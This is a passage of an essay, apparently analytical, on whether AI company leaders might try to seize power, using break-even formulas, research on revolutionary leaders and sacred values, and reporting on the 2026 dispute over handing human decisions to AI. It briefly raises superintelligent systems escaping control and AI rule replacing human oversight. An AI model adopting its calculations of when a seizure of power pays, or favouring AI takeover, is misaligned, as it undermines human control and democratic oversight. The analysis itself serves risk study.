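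A leader who is sure what the other will do should do the same. Holding back yields 100 rather than 80 if the other holds back, and moving yields 30 rather than 0 if the other moves. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or stag hunt. The economist Thomas Schelling described the same problem in 1960 with an armed householder who meets an armed burglar at night. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

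Let q now be the first leader's estimate of the chance that the second will move. Holding back is worth 100(1 − q), and moving is worth 80(1 − q) + 30q. The two are equal when q is 0.4, so moving pays if the leader thinks the rival is more than 40 percent likely to move. In general:

q* = (a − b) / [(a − b) + (c − d)]

Here a is the value to a leader if nobody seizes power, b if the leader moves alone, c if both leader and rival move, and d if the rival moves alone. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

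| Assumption | a | b | c | d | q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 100 | 80 | 30 | 0 | 40% |
| The rival would rule terribly | 100 | 80 | −20 | −100 | 20% |
| The rival would rule tolerably | 100 | 80 | 60 | 60 | Moving never pays |
| The authorities stop half of all attempts | 100 | 40 | 27.5 | 50 | Moving never pays |
| The leader has twice as much to lose | 200 | 180 | 80 | 0 | 20% |

A leader's distrust of a rival depends on both how likely the rival is to seize power and how badly the rival would rule. A leader who expected tolerable treatment would have no reason to seize power first, however ambitious the rival was.

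In the last row, doubling the value of the leader's present life halves the distrust needed to justify moving, the opposite of what the argument from wealth implies. This assumes that the leader would keep that life while ruling and that ruling would cost no more than before. If the costs of ruling and fighting doubled too, the threshold would stay at 40 percent. The fourth row is the most encouraging, because even a leader who is sure that the rival will move does better by holding back. A leader who tries and fails ends up with 0, while one who holds back keeps 100 whenever the authorities stop the rival.

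Forty percent is a lot of suspicion, but leaders who fear each other can reach it even if each thinks the other probably doesn't want power. Suppose the first leader sees a 10 percent chance that the second simply wants power and, if not, a 35 percent chance that the second will move out of fear of the first. The total chance is 41.5 percent, so the first leader should move despite being 90 percent sure that the rival has no wish to rule. With several rivals, a leader needs less suspicion of each one. If there are five independent rivals, a 10 percent suspicion of each makes it about 41 percent likely that at least one will move.

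Time pressure makes this fear worse. Amodei worries that whoever is ahead may become hard to catch, because each generation of AI can help design the next. A lab leader who believed this would think it risky to wait and see what a rival did.

The payoffs are invented, and real leaders have more than two choices. They can also talk to each other or tell the government what they suspect. A leader motivated only by fear would usually do better to go to the government than to attempt a coup, provided that they trusted the government and there was still time.

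### Mutual checks, and the difference between racing and seizing power

Fear of a rival is also a good reason to support oversight, which would make both the rival and the leader less likely to succeed in seizing power. Suppose inspectors could stop four out of five attempts. A leader who thought a rival was 50 percent likely to try would then face only a 10 percent chance of being ruled by that rival, so holding back would be worth 90. Trying to seize power would be worth at most 16, because the inspectors would usually stop this leader too.

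Some of the leaders' current proposals would reduce this fear. The first step of Amodei's plan gives outside evaluators ongoing access to a company, much like an employee's, and Anthropic committed to it without waiting for others. The evaluators would check safety practices and report incidents, but their access would also make a secret project harder to hide. A company that lets outsiders watch it gives its rivals less reason to fear it, even if the rivals don't do the same. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes requiring such evaluators by law, along with audits and speed limits on AI that improves itself. He also welcomes a hotline between the United States and China for reporting incidents.

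Other steps, including the limits Amodei wants, depend on coordination across the industry, as Umoh's *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* observes. The article adds that Altman has also argued for pacing and suggested that the companies are discussing collective action. A company might take this position because it is willing to hold back if the others do, like a player in an assurance game, or because it wants credit for caution without giving up any advantage. Amodei notes that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult and need the government's support.

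Leaders may also distrust whoever would oversee them. Amodei considers democratic governments a greater danger than AI companies, so a leader who agrees with him could reasonably hesitate to give a government control over AI. The media scholar Dave Karpf argues instead, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), that the industry should not police itself. He grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for limits. The leaders' own statements support Karpf's argument, because if each of them says that the others cannot be trusted with this much power, an outsider has little reason to trust any one of them.

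The other reply is that racing to build AI is not seizing power. In the documented cases, people who feared a rival responded by founding a company, raising money, leaving, suing or writing an essay, all of which are lawful. Brockman's 2017 plan was for OpenAI to begin as a nonprofit, then become a for-profit company and eventually a government project. In 2018 he told Musk that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies" and that OpenAI was unwilling to destroy the world in a close race. Amodei says his strategy is not to rush to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, though he admits that the strategy works better for a company in the lead and that leading speeds up the field.

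This reply is right about the leaders' conduct so far. Fear of Google helped to create OpenAI, and distrust within OpenAI helped to create Anthropic and xAI. The main result has been more competitors, which makes it harder for any one of them to dominate. But the "dictatorship" that Brockman and Sutskever described might require only control of the company that built AGI. If they were right, a leader could win the race lawfully and only then have to decide whether to remain answerable to anyone.

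Amodei suggests in *The Adolescence of Technology* that companies publicly commit not to stockpile military hardware and not to let any individual use large amounts of computing power without accountability. A leader who wants only to prevent a rival's dictatorship would lose little by making this commitment and letting outsiders enforce it, especially if rivals had to do the same.

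## Ideological conviction and willingness to take risks

A leader who fears a rival might be satisfied with a world in which nobody dominates, but a leader with an ideology may not be, because they want to bring about a particular kind of society. Ideology here means a doctrine about how society should be ordered that its holder would make large sacrifices to advance. That willingness distinguishes it from an opinion, which anyone can hold without giving anything up, and from self-interest, which gives nobody a reason to accept a personal loss. For example, someone who would go to prison rather than pay taxes probably has an ideology, not just an opinion that taxes are too high.

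Some people in AI have put their convictions ahead of money. Alexander gives the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in equity. Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026, probably giving up millions, because he thought the company was "gambling with our lives". Neither was so rich that the money couldn't have mattered. But both only resigned and spoke out, so strong conviction about AI doesn't by itself lead people towards seizing power.

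### Revolutionaries and former rebels in office

Political scientists have studied conviction mostly in people who fought a government and later ran one. *Measuring Revolution* (Colgan 2012) introduced a dataset of revolutionary governments and leaders from 1945 to 2004. Revolutionary leaders tended to be younger than other leaders, stay in office longer and be more prone to international conflict. Colgan's 2013 article defines revolutionary leaders as people who personally helped to transform a state's social, political and economic relationships by overthrowing or rejecting its main institutions, so a general who merely replaces one president with another doesn't count.

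Horowitz and Stam (2012), in *How Prior Military Experience Influences The Future Militarized Behavior Of Leaders*, studied more than 2,500 heads of state between 1875 and 2004. They controlled for the country's power and political system, the leader's age and recent threats from abroad. Former rebels were 58 percent more likely than other leaders to start a militarised dispute, such as a threat or use of force against another state. Their chance of doing so in any one year was about 17 percent, compared with about 11 percent for other leaders. In the main model, a rebel past had no clear effect on starting full wars.

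An Arms Control Wonk article (2015) reports that former rebels were five times more likely to pursue nuclear weapons than similar leaders who had never rebelled. *Why Leaders Fight* (Horowitz, Stam and Ellis, 2015) examines how life before office shapes a leader's tolerance for risk. Its chapter *The Experiences That Matter I* considers military service, rebellion, age and education together.

It is less clear that ideology explains the effect. Horowitz and Stam found an effect of almost the same size, 55 percent, among leaders who had served in an ordinary army without seeing combat, and such service requires no doctrine about society. They also count Charles de Gaulle as a former rebel, though he was resisting an occupation, not trying to remake France from nothing.

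The bigger problem is that rebellion selects for people who take risks. Most rebellions fail, and failure often means prison or death, so cautious people seldom join one and almost never lead it. Rebels who reach office might have taken risks there whatever they believed. Horowitz and Stam showed that the result held after they controlled for recent civil war, revolutionary leadership as Colgan defines it, and coming to power irregularly. These controls account for the situation a leader inherits, but not for a temperament the leader already had.

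Their figures offer slight evidence that temperament matters. If rebels started disputes only because they had learned that force works, those who had won should start more than those who had lost. Before controls, 36 percent of the observations for losers included a new dispute, compared with 24 percent for winners. With controls, neither winning nor losing made a clear difference. Wars fit the learning explanation better, because leaders who had won a rebellion were over 50 percent more likely to start a war. Van Orden (2019), in *The Foreign Policies of Revolutionary Leaders*, instead proposes that identity and emotion lead revolutionary leaders to take gambles.

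Kim (2016), in *Revolutionary Leaders and Mass Killing*, comes closer to separating doctrine from willingness to take risks. Between 1955 and 2004, revolutionary leaders were more likely than others to begin a genocide or a mass killing of political opponents, even when they had already ruled for ten to twenty-five years. Leaders who had taken power in other unconstitutional ways, such as coups, were not significantly more likely to do so, although coups are also dangerous. Among revolutionaries, the pattern held only for those with exclusionary ideologies, which treat some group as outside the community that deserves protection.

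The content of a leader's ideology seems to matter as well as how strongly they believe it, which a taste for risk alone would not explain. Kim points out that revolutionaries also tend to command disciplined and loyal organisations, so they differ from coup leaders in more than belief. Still, it seems unwise to judge AI leaders only by the intensity of their convictions.

### A rich landowner's son

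Fidel Castro, one of the former rebels whom Horowitz and Stam name, came from a wealthy family. His father had built up a large sugar estate in eastern Cuba. Castro trained as a lawyer and was running for Congress in 1952 when Fulgencio Batista seized power and cancelled the election. The next year Castro led a small, badly armed attack on an army barracks. It failed, soldiers killed dozens of his followers, and a court sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

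Castro left prison under an amnesty after less than two years, went to Mexico, and returned to Cuba by boat in 1956 with 81 others. Batista's forces killed, captured or scattered most of them within days. He took power in January 1959, and his government's land reform later took land from his own family.

Castro was a lawyer with a rich father and could have lived comfortably. Premise 4 implies that the failed barracks attack should have deterred him from trying again, since he had now seen the consequences of failure. Instead he accepted odds that look terrible even in hindsight. But the fortune was his father's and came nowhere near a billion dollars, so his case is a weak test of diminishing returns. He had also been pursuing office lawfully until Batista made that impossible. And he is a single case that stands out because it is striking, while plenty of other Cuban landowners' sons never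 took up arms.

### When a better offer makes people angrier

Castro's persistence would be easier to understand if he held what psychologists call a sacred value, one that its holder refuses to trade for money or other material benefits. *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) tested what happens when someone proposes such a trade, surveying 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

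Each group answered questions about hypothetical peace deals that required a painful compromise. The researchers randomly gave a third of the participants the basic deal, a third the basic deal plus a material benefit, and a third the basic deal plus a symbolic sacrifice by the other side. The table shows one of the two deals that each group considered.

| Participants and basic deal | Added material benefit | Added symbolic sacrifice |
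|---|---|---|
| Settlers: Israel gives up 99 percent of the West Bank | The United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up any claim to a right of return |
| Refugees: Palestinians give up the right to return to homes in Israel | The United States and European Union pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
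| Students: Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel formally gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |

All the participants opposed compromise, but some, whom Ginges and colleagues called moral absolutists, said they would oppose it however much their people gained. Absolutists made up 46 percent of the settlers, 54 percent of the students and around 80 percent of the refugees. The material benefit reduced anger and support for violence among the other settlers and students, as an economist would expect, but increased both among absolutists in all three groups.

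Symbolic sacrifices worked much better, although they added nothing material to the deal and didn't make people more confident that it would succeed. They cut the odds of intense support for violence among settlers by three-quarters and nearly halved the odds that refugees would feel joy at news of a suicide attack.

The values need not be religious. Scott Atran, one of the researchers, writes in an article for Library of Social Science (2018) that similar offers also backfired over Iran's right to nuclear capability, which had no religious meaning at first. In *Why does Existential Threat Promote Intergroup Violence?*, a study of young Israeli Jews, support for violence had more to do with justice than with practical benefit, even when the chances of success were low. A break-even probability is of little use for predicting what people who think that way will do, because they don't base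 the decision on the odds.

These findings are easy to overstate. The peace deals were hypothetical, and saying that one supports violence is much easier than committing it. Brain studies suggest that people weigh costs less when a sacred value is at stake, but the most direct studies used ideologically extreme samples, as *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* points out. Most people in the same conflict seem willing to bargain. *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* used representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians and found that both groups preferred 55 of 256 possible deals to the status quo. The deals they liked most tangibly improved daily life.

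Refusing to give up something sacred is also different from trying to seize power. The experiments are most relevant to a leader who is about to lose a company they regard as a mission. If a government took over the company and offered a generous price, a leader who cared about money might be reassured, but one who thought the mission was beyond price might be enraged. Protecting the mission under the new arrangement could achieve more than doubling the payment.

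### What technologists say they believe

Technologists hold several doctrines about AI and society, and these would give a leader quite different reasons to want power.

Accelerationists want technology to advance as fast as possible. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), Marc Andreessen, who finances AI companies but doesn't run a frontier lab, argued that slowing AI would cost lives and that preventing life-saving AI is a form of murder. Someone who believes this has a strong reason to resist a government that regulates AI. But the manifesto also celebrates free markets and names authoritarianism and central planning as enemies, so one person using AI to rule would conflict with its principles.

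Techno-libertarians hope that technology will free people from the state. Peter Thiel wrote in *The Education of a Libertarian* (2009), "I no longer believe that freedom and democracy are compatible." Someone who believes this has one less possible objection to seizing power. But Thiel spent the rest of the essay looking for ways to escape politics, through the internet, outer space and settlements at sea. Wanting to escape the state is different from wanting to run it, at least while escape seems possible.

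Others think that AI should, or will, succeed humanity. In a 2017 blog post, *The Merge*, Sam Altman wrote that people could either launch digital intelligence and then fade away or merge with it, and he preferred merging. Elon Musk says Larry Page once called him a "speciesist" for putting humans ahead of digital minds. Page has published little on the subject, so the evidence for his view comes mainly from Musk, a rival. A person who welcomed succession would have little interest in ruling humans, since humans would soon stop mattering, but might also care less about whether they agreed.

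Safety-driven developers think that powerful AI is coming anyway and that careful people should be among those who build it. Dario Amodei is the clearest example, and Alexander has traced how early his concerns began. On 27 October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when Amodei had no job in technology, he debated how to handle the dangers of superintelligence with the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, in a discussion whose record runs to 62 pages. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that companies might neglect safety in an arms race and that he hoped they could learn to cooperate. That year he hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI laboratories that might eventually work with an international body resembling NATO.

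This is good evidence against the theory that AI companies invented the danger to sell products or capture regulators. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* makes the subtler complaint that when Altman and Musk warn of catastrophe while racing to build the technology, they are engaged in "politics masked as predictions". A sincere warning can also serve a political purpose. Alexander's evidence also doesn't show how much Amodei would give up for his belief, because building AI carefully has so far made him very rich. The 2017 plan is also reassuring, since it would have shared control among many organisations.

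Some critics think the similarities among these doctrines matter more than the disagreements. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* describes how the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres traced the race to seven interlocking ideologies, which include a concern for the far future. The grouping includes people who bitterly oppose each other in practice. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares want a worldwide, indefinite ban on frontier AI research. But according to an article in Arc, Torres has observed that even they think a benevolent superintelligence might be possible one day, and that creating a safe one would ultimately be desirable. On that view, they disagree with the companies about when and how to build it, and much less about whether anyone should.

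*The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* (Torres, 2026) mainly argues that AI companies talk about respecting democracy while deploying extremely dangerous technology without the consent of the people it endangers. "Tyrannical" seems too strong for a lawful business that a legislature could still ban. A company that obeys the law hasn't seized power, even if it sells a new technology without a public vote, as companies usually do.

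The charge is harder to dismiss if the companies are right about what they are building. A superintelligent system that escaped control, or that gave its owner control of everyone else, could leave the public unable to reverse the decision to build it. A leader who accepts that risk on other people's behalf, out of an ideological belief that they will benefit, has already decided that some public decisions can be made without the public's consent. Overthrowing a government would be far more extreme, but the justification would be similar.

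### Lawful ways to win

Unlike many revolutionaries, who had little lawful access to power and little to lose, AI leaders already have considerable access and a lot to lose. We can use the earlier break-even formula to see how much this difference matters.

Let D be how much a leader values the success of their doctrine, in the same units as V and L. Let r be the chance that the doctrine prevails lawfully. Assume for now that a successful seizure would guarantee the doctrine's success and that a failed one would doom it. The present position is then worth rD, so success adds (1 − r)D and failure loses rD. With logarithmic utility and a $10 billion fortune, the break-even probability becomes:

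p* = (11.5 + rD) / (20.7 + D)

| Strength of conviction (D) | p* if r is 1% | p* if r is 50% | p* if r is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56% | 56% | 56% |
| 20 | 29% | 53% | 68% |
| 100 | 10% | 51% | 76% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 50% | 80% |

As a leader's conviction grows, money matters less, and p*, the lowest chance of success that justifies attempting a seizure, approaches r, the chance that the cause would win by lawful methods. A leader who cares only about the cause should therefore attempt a seizure only if it is more likely to work than lawful methods are. This means ideology doesn't always make the gamble more attractive. If the cause is already winning, a leader who believes in it should be more cautious than one who believes in nothing, because a failed coup would ruin the cause along with the leader. Castro in 1953, however, would have put r close to zero, so even a small chance of success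 could have justified an attempt.

For AI leaders, r depends on which doctrine they hold. A leader who only wants powerful AI to exist soon is getting that through ordinary business. One who wants a society without taxes, or one that lets AI systems replace people, can't expect voters to agree. A leader's estimate of r could also drop sharply if a government banned their work. The table shows how quickly the threshold would then fall for a strong believer.

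A successful seizure might also fail to produce the society the leader wanted. Colgan and Weeks, in *Revolution, Personalist Dictatorships, and International Conflict* (2014), show that revolutions frequently end in regimes without institutions strong enough to restrain the ruler. Let k be the chance that a successful seizure leads to the intended society. A very strong believer then needs a chance of success of at least r/k. If r is 40 percent and k is 50 percent, that threshold is 80 percent. If r is greater than k, the threshold is above 100 percent, so no plan can meet it.

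This protection depends on leaders judging the odds accurately, and leaders with strong ideological convictions may misjudge them. Kim cites research showing that people who tolerate risk tend to overestimate the chance of gains and underestimate the chance of losses. A leader who is sure they would rule wisely will also estimate k at close to 100 percent, though there is little in the history of revolutions to justify that estimate.

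Founding a company also selects for risk-taking, but founders who fail usually lose money and some pride, while rebels who fail may die. Rebels and AI leaders also differ in their experience of exclusion. *Neural and Behavioral Correlates of Sacred Values and Vulnerability to Violent Extremism* reports that social exclusion makes people who identify strongly with a group behave more extremely on its behalf. AI leaders may feel misunderstood, but few people are less excluded, since they meet presidents and testify to legislatures.

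### Commitment to democracy as an ideology

Democracy and the rule of law are also doctrines about how society should be ordered, and people have gone to prison and died for them. A leader who firmly believed in either would refuse to seize power however much they stood to gain, even if they were poor, so the argument from wealth is unnecessary in their case.

In the formula, k is zero for someone who wants a society that governs itself, because a society under an illegitimate ruler does not govern itself. Many people would simply say that overthrowing a government is wrong. *Omission and Compromise* notes that communities can treat core secular values as sacred and inviolable. If a leader's commitment to democracy is sacred in this way, the experiments on peace deals suggest that a larger prize would make a proposed coup more disgusting to them.

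Some evidence suggests that people give democracy this sort of weight in a real conflict. *Current and Future Costs of Intractable Conflicts* suggests that non-religious Israelis may change their attitudes to the conflict when they learn that it threatens their country's democracy. But it is much easier for ordinary citizens to change their attitudes than for a leader to give up power, and nobody has measured what an AI leader would sacrifice for democracy.

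Ginges and colleagues note that people who won't trade a sacred value for money may still trade it for a different sacred value. A leader who cares deeply about both democracy and human survival might therefore suspend democracy if it seemed to endanger survival. Coup leaders often say they are rescuing the constitution and will hold elections soon. Such a promise might work on a hesitant democrat much as the symbolic sacrifices worked on the settlers and refugees, by making the loss feel honourable without changing who was in charge.

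Outsiders can't easily tell which leaders would stick to their principles. Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in private that they wanted to avoid a dictatorship, and several leaders have said similar things in public, but these statements required no sacrifice. Obeying an unwelcome law is better evidence if the leader could have got away with defying it. Anthropic had little choice about complying with the export controls of June 2026, so its compliance is weak evidence of what its leaders would do if they could safely refuse.

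## The wish to shape humanity's long-term future

A leader might care mainly about how humanity fares over the next million years, whereas most political doctrines concern how people should live over the next few decades. The leader might also believe that whoever controls AI will largely determine that long-term future. How strongly this would tempt the leader to seize power depends on how much of the future they would need to control.

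### Satiable and scope-sensitive values

A person who wants a good life for their family and friends has satiable values, because extra resources are of little use once everyone they love is safe, healthy and comfortable. Someone who wants as many flourishing lives as possible considers twice as many such lives about twice as good, no matter how many there already are. These values are called scope-sensitive.

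The two might live much the same way on Earth, but they would want different things from a galaxy. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, an essay on wealth after superhuman AI, Alexander notes that there are about 3,000 billionaires and 400 billion stars, which works out to about 133 million stars each. The family-minded person would have no use for a second star, while the other could settle people around all 133 million and still want more.

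In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that for every second we delay settling the thousands of galaxies nearest to ours, 100 trillion potential lives are lost, even if we count only biological humans.

Suppose a leader expects to lawfully acquire 0.01 percent of humanity's resources, such as $10 billion out of $100 trillion. If they tried to seize power, they would get everything if they succeeded and nothing if they failed. If 0.01 percent already gives a family-minded leader 99.9 percent of what they want, they would need a 99.9 percent chance of success for the attempt to be worthwhile. A leader with scope-sensitive values would need only a 0.01 percent chance.

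Premise 1 could be true of both leaders, since another billion might not improve either one's own life. But the leader with scope-sensitive values wants resources for other people's lives, and so still wants more after becoming personally comfortable. Premise 3 is false for this leader, who values control of the future above any amount of money because no fortune can buy the authority to decide who may settle other planets or what values AI systems must have. This leader would also consider prison, which premise 4 counts as a heavy loss, minor compared with trillions of lives.

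Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay loses only a small fraction of the total, whereas extinction loses all of it. He calculated that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. A leader who accepts this reasoning has to count any extra risk that seizing power would create. But if they expect their rule to make the future twice as good, they will still think seizing power is worth one extra percentage point of risk.

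### Choices that could become permanent

Rulers have always died, and their successors have often changed course. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could remove this limit on a ruler's influence. AI systems could store a detailed record of someone's values, keep many copies to correct errors, and run institutions that pursued those values for millions or perhaps trillions of years. If that is right, the person in charge when such systems first appear could influence the future more than anyone born later.

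Shares of wealth might become permanent too. Alexander responds in his essay to the argument that once AI does all the work, including founding companies, everyone will earn the same return on their investments, so the rich will stay exactly as far ahead as they started. He gives eight reasons to doubt this, and thinks it pretty likely that governments would intervene, for instance by taxing wealth.

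A fixed share of the future would suit a leader with satiable values very well. But a leader with scope-sensitive values would have the same 0.01 percent forever, and might see the years before shares became fixed as the last chance to get more.

### Musk's city on Mars

At a space conference in 2016, Elon Musk presented his plans for settling Mars and said that his only motive for accumulating personal assets was to fund them.

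The plans came up again in 2017, during the negotiation over who would control OpenAI. Musk reportedly wanted $80 billion for the city. According to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out*, he also said he needed full control because he had suffered from not having it in the past, and he surprised the others by mentioning his children controlling AGI when they discussed succession. Greg Brockman gave much the same account at the 2026 trial. He testified that Musk would decide for himself when to give up that control, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Elon Musk sought $80B for Mars colonization, OpenAI president says in trial*.

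Both accounts come from people whom Musk was suing. *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk* (Legum, 2026) reports that Musk, in his own testimony, complained that OpenAI had used his $38 million of "essentially free funding" to build an $800 billion company. The claim about Mars is easy to believe because it matches what he had said publicly a year earlier. The claim about control is more doubtful because his 2017 email said his initial control would soon shrink.

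Settling Mars would be very expensive, but it may require only a limited amount of money. If Musk wants a second home for humanity in case of disaster on Earth, one self-sustaining city would be enough. His guess of $80 billion for the city was several times his fortune in 2017. By late 2026 he had about 12 times his guess, yet he had recently asked Tesla for more shares. Perhaps the city will cost far more than he guessed, or perhaps he can't spend his fortune without selling the companies he needs for the project. He has also spoken of extending consciousness to the stars, which no amount of money could complete.

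A ruler could pay for a city on Mars more easily. The US government spends about $7 trillion a year, so $80 billion is roughly four days' spending. But the city would depend on supplies from Earth for decades, and a coup could wreck the economy that provides them. Musk already controls the leading rocket company, so he can pursue this goal lawfully.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, AI companies argued in public about whether humans should keep making the important decisions. Mills (2026), in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, reported for Axios a common view inside Anthropic that humanity should surrender some decision-making to superintelligent AI. On this view, once AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. Mills also described an old Anthropic slide,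 made public in a lawsuit, whose "vision for a better world" was a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

Some of the evidence comes from Dario Amodei, who said in February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", but also that humans should stay in charge in many cases even if they decided worse. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he imagines an economy in which AI systems give resources to people according to what the systems think is worth rewarding. He presents this as one of several possibilities, alongside a universal basic income, and says all of them have plenty of possible problems.

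Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains its AI, Claude, not to undermine human oversight. Amodei called the suggestion that he wanted to surrender human free will "absurd". He wrote that handing governance to AI was "a terrible idea", but that letting AI drive a car or design a drug was a separate matter on which he had mixed views (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*).

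Readers disagreed about whether to believe him. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that he hadn't addressed his earlier remarks. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that it is reasonable to infer support for a handover from his writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the denial consistent with Amodei's past public statements and doubts that the company ever fully approved the 2023 slide.

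His rivals' stated positions are close to his. Sam Altman also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). On 30 November, Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. They proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, but named neither a first limit nor anyone to enforce it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They also said that OpenAI had paused training its most capable models in September despite a real competitive disadvantage, which is better evidence of sincerity than a statement of principle.

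People in the industry may more often be resigned to AI taking over from humans than enthusiastic about it. Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI, describes a "silent consensus" that it will happen. In a Harvard lecture, he said that people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it's good (*OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, The Harvard Crimson, 2026). In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes someone building AI at a large company who didn't want humanity to end up under an AI ruler, but saw no other option and thought it much better than everyone dying.

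Neither side of this dispute was arguing for rule by a company leader. A leader who sincerely wanted AI to govern would have little reason to rule personally, and could shape the future more by choosing the AI's values than by giving orders. "Human control" doesn't specify which humans are in control, so a dictator with perfectly obedient AI systems would fit the phrase, though that is clearly not what Altman and Brockman say they mean. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for individual freedom and says that competition helps prevent a concentration of power.

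### Reasons to share control

Few people act as if twice as many lives were twice as good. In a survey from the early 1990s, the economist William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. But scope-sensitive values are probably more common among people who build AI. Such values are influential in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, which Williams describes as highly influential in frontier AI companies, especially Anthropic.

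A leader who does have such values may be able to get most of what they want by trading. Suppose an expansionist wants as many happy lives as possible, while a conservationist mainly wants the Solar System left as it is. If each controls half of everything, the expansionist can promise to protect the Solar System in return for the distant galaxies, and both get nearly all they want. Shulman and Bostrom's *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021) gives a similar example, in which humans keep 0.01 percent of all resources and the rest goes to digital minds that benefit far more from them. A utilitarian would lose only 0.01 percent of the possible value, and ordinary humans might still get over 90 percent of the benefit of owning everything.

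Trade is harder between two people who both want everything. To someone with scope-sensitive values, a guaranteed half of everything is worth exactly as much as a 50 percent chance of getting it all, so risk aversion won't make them settle. Both people still gain from a deal if fighting would waste resources, or if they can design a society they both like. If each would rate the joint design at 80 percent of their own ideal, neither should fight unless their chance of winning is above 80 percent.

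Moral uncertainty is also a reason to share power. A leader might be 60 percent sure of their own view of what makes a future good. If they rule alone and the view is wrong, the future may be worth almost nothing, so on average they can expect about 60 percent of the best outcome. A future shared among several moral views might be 80 percent as good as the best outcome whichever view is right, so this leader should prefer to share.

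They should also doubt their judgement that they would rule well. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), by Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, explains that when several people can each take a drastic step alone, the one who takes it tends to be whoever most overestimates its benefits. As with a strong desire for power, a mistake that is unlikely in any one leader is much more likely in at least one of six.

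The break-even formula can combine these points. Let m be how good the future will be if the leader does nothing, k how good it will be after a successful seizure, and f how good after a failed one, each as a percentage of the best future the leader can imagine. Then:

p* = (m − f) / (k − f)

| What the leader believes | m | k | f | p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lawful future is almost worthless | 0.01 | 100 | 0 | 0.01% |
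| The lawful future is fairly good, and failure costs only the leader's own share | 50 | 100 | 49.995 | 0.01% |
| The lawful future is fairly good, and a failed attempt halves its value | 50 | 100 | 25 | 33% |
| Trade makes the lawful future very good, and a failed attempt halves its value | 90 | 100 | 45 | 82% |
| As above, but the leader doubts they would rule well | 90 | 80 | 45 | No plan is good enough |

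The second row is the most worrying. A leader can expect a fairly good future without ruling it and still accept terrible odds, because they think a failed attempt would leave that future almost intact. Trade and a decent lawful future deter this leader only if they think a failed attempt would do real damage. It might well do so, for instance by starting a war or letting dangerous AI systems escape. Doubt about their own rule deters them however much damage a failed attempt would do, provided that the doubt brings k below m.

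### Why a confident leader may not be persuaded

Someone who is 95 percent sure of their moral view would expect to do better by ruling alone than by sharing a future worth 80 percent. They can also answer the point about moral uncertainty by promising to reflect after seizing power, with superhuman AI to advise them. But nobody could then make them reflect or accept an unwelcome answer, and their AI advisers might have learned to agree with them.

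A leader who expects to control everything also has less reason to trade, since they could take what they want. A weaker leader might want a deal but fear that the stronger side would break it as soon as it could. *Convergence and Compromise* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) suggests that trade could secure much of the future's value, but that threats or a concentration of power could prevent this.

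A confident leader needs a reason for restraint that doesn't depend on how well they would rule, such as the firm commitment to democracy described earlier. Amodei gave such a reason in his reply to Axios. By Castro's account, Amodei compared rule by AI to autocracy and argued that more efficient decisions by a central authority wouldn't justify giving up self-determination. The same principle rules out a wise and well-meaning human dictator.

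## Radical life extension

A leader who cares little about people millions of years from now may still want to live much longer. Radical life extension, which means extending healthy life far beyond the present human maximum, is the clearest case of something a billionaire might want but cannot buy. Good doctors help rich people reach old age, but they don't help them live far beyond the ages other old people reach. Pinchas Cohen (2025), dean of the USC Leonard Davis School, says that average life expectancy has climbed but the maximum has not, and that there is no evidence anyone is going to exceed 120. One person has, Jeanne Calment of France, who died in 1997 at 122.

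Diminishing returns to money do not weaken this motive and may strengthen it. If leaders live as well as premise 4 implies, each extra year is worth more to them than to someone whose life is hard. NewLimit, which develops medicines against ageing, similarly predicts that health will become more valuable as the world gets richer.

### From mice to the first patients
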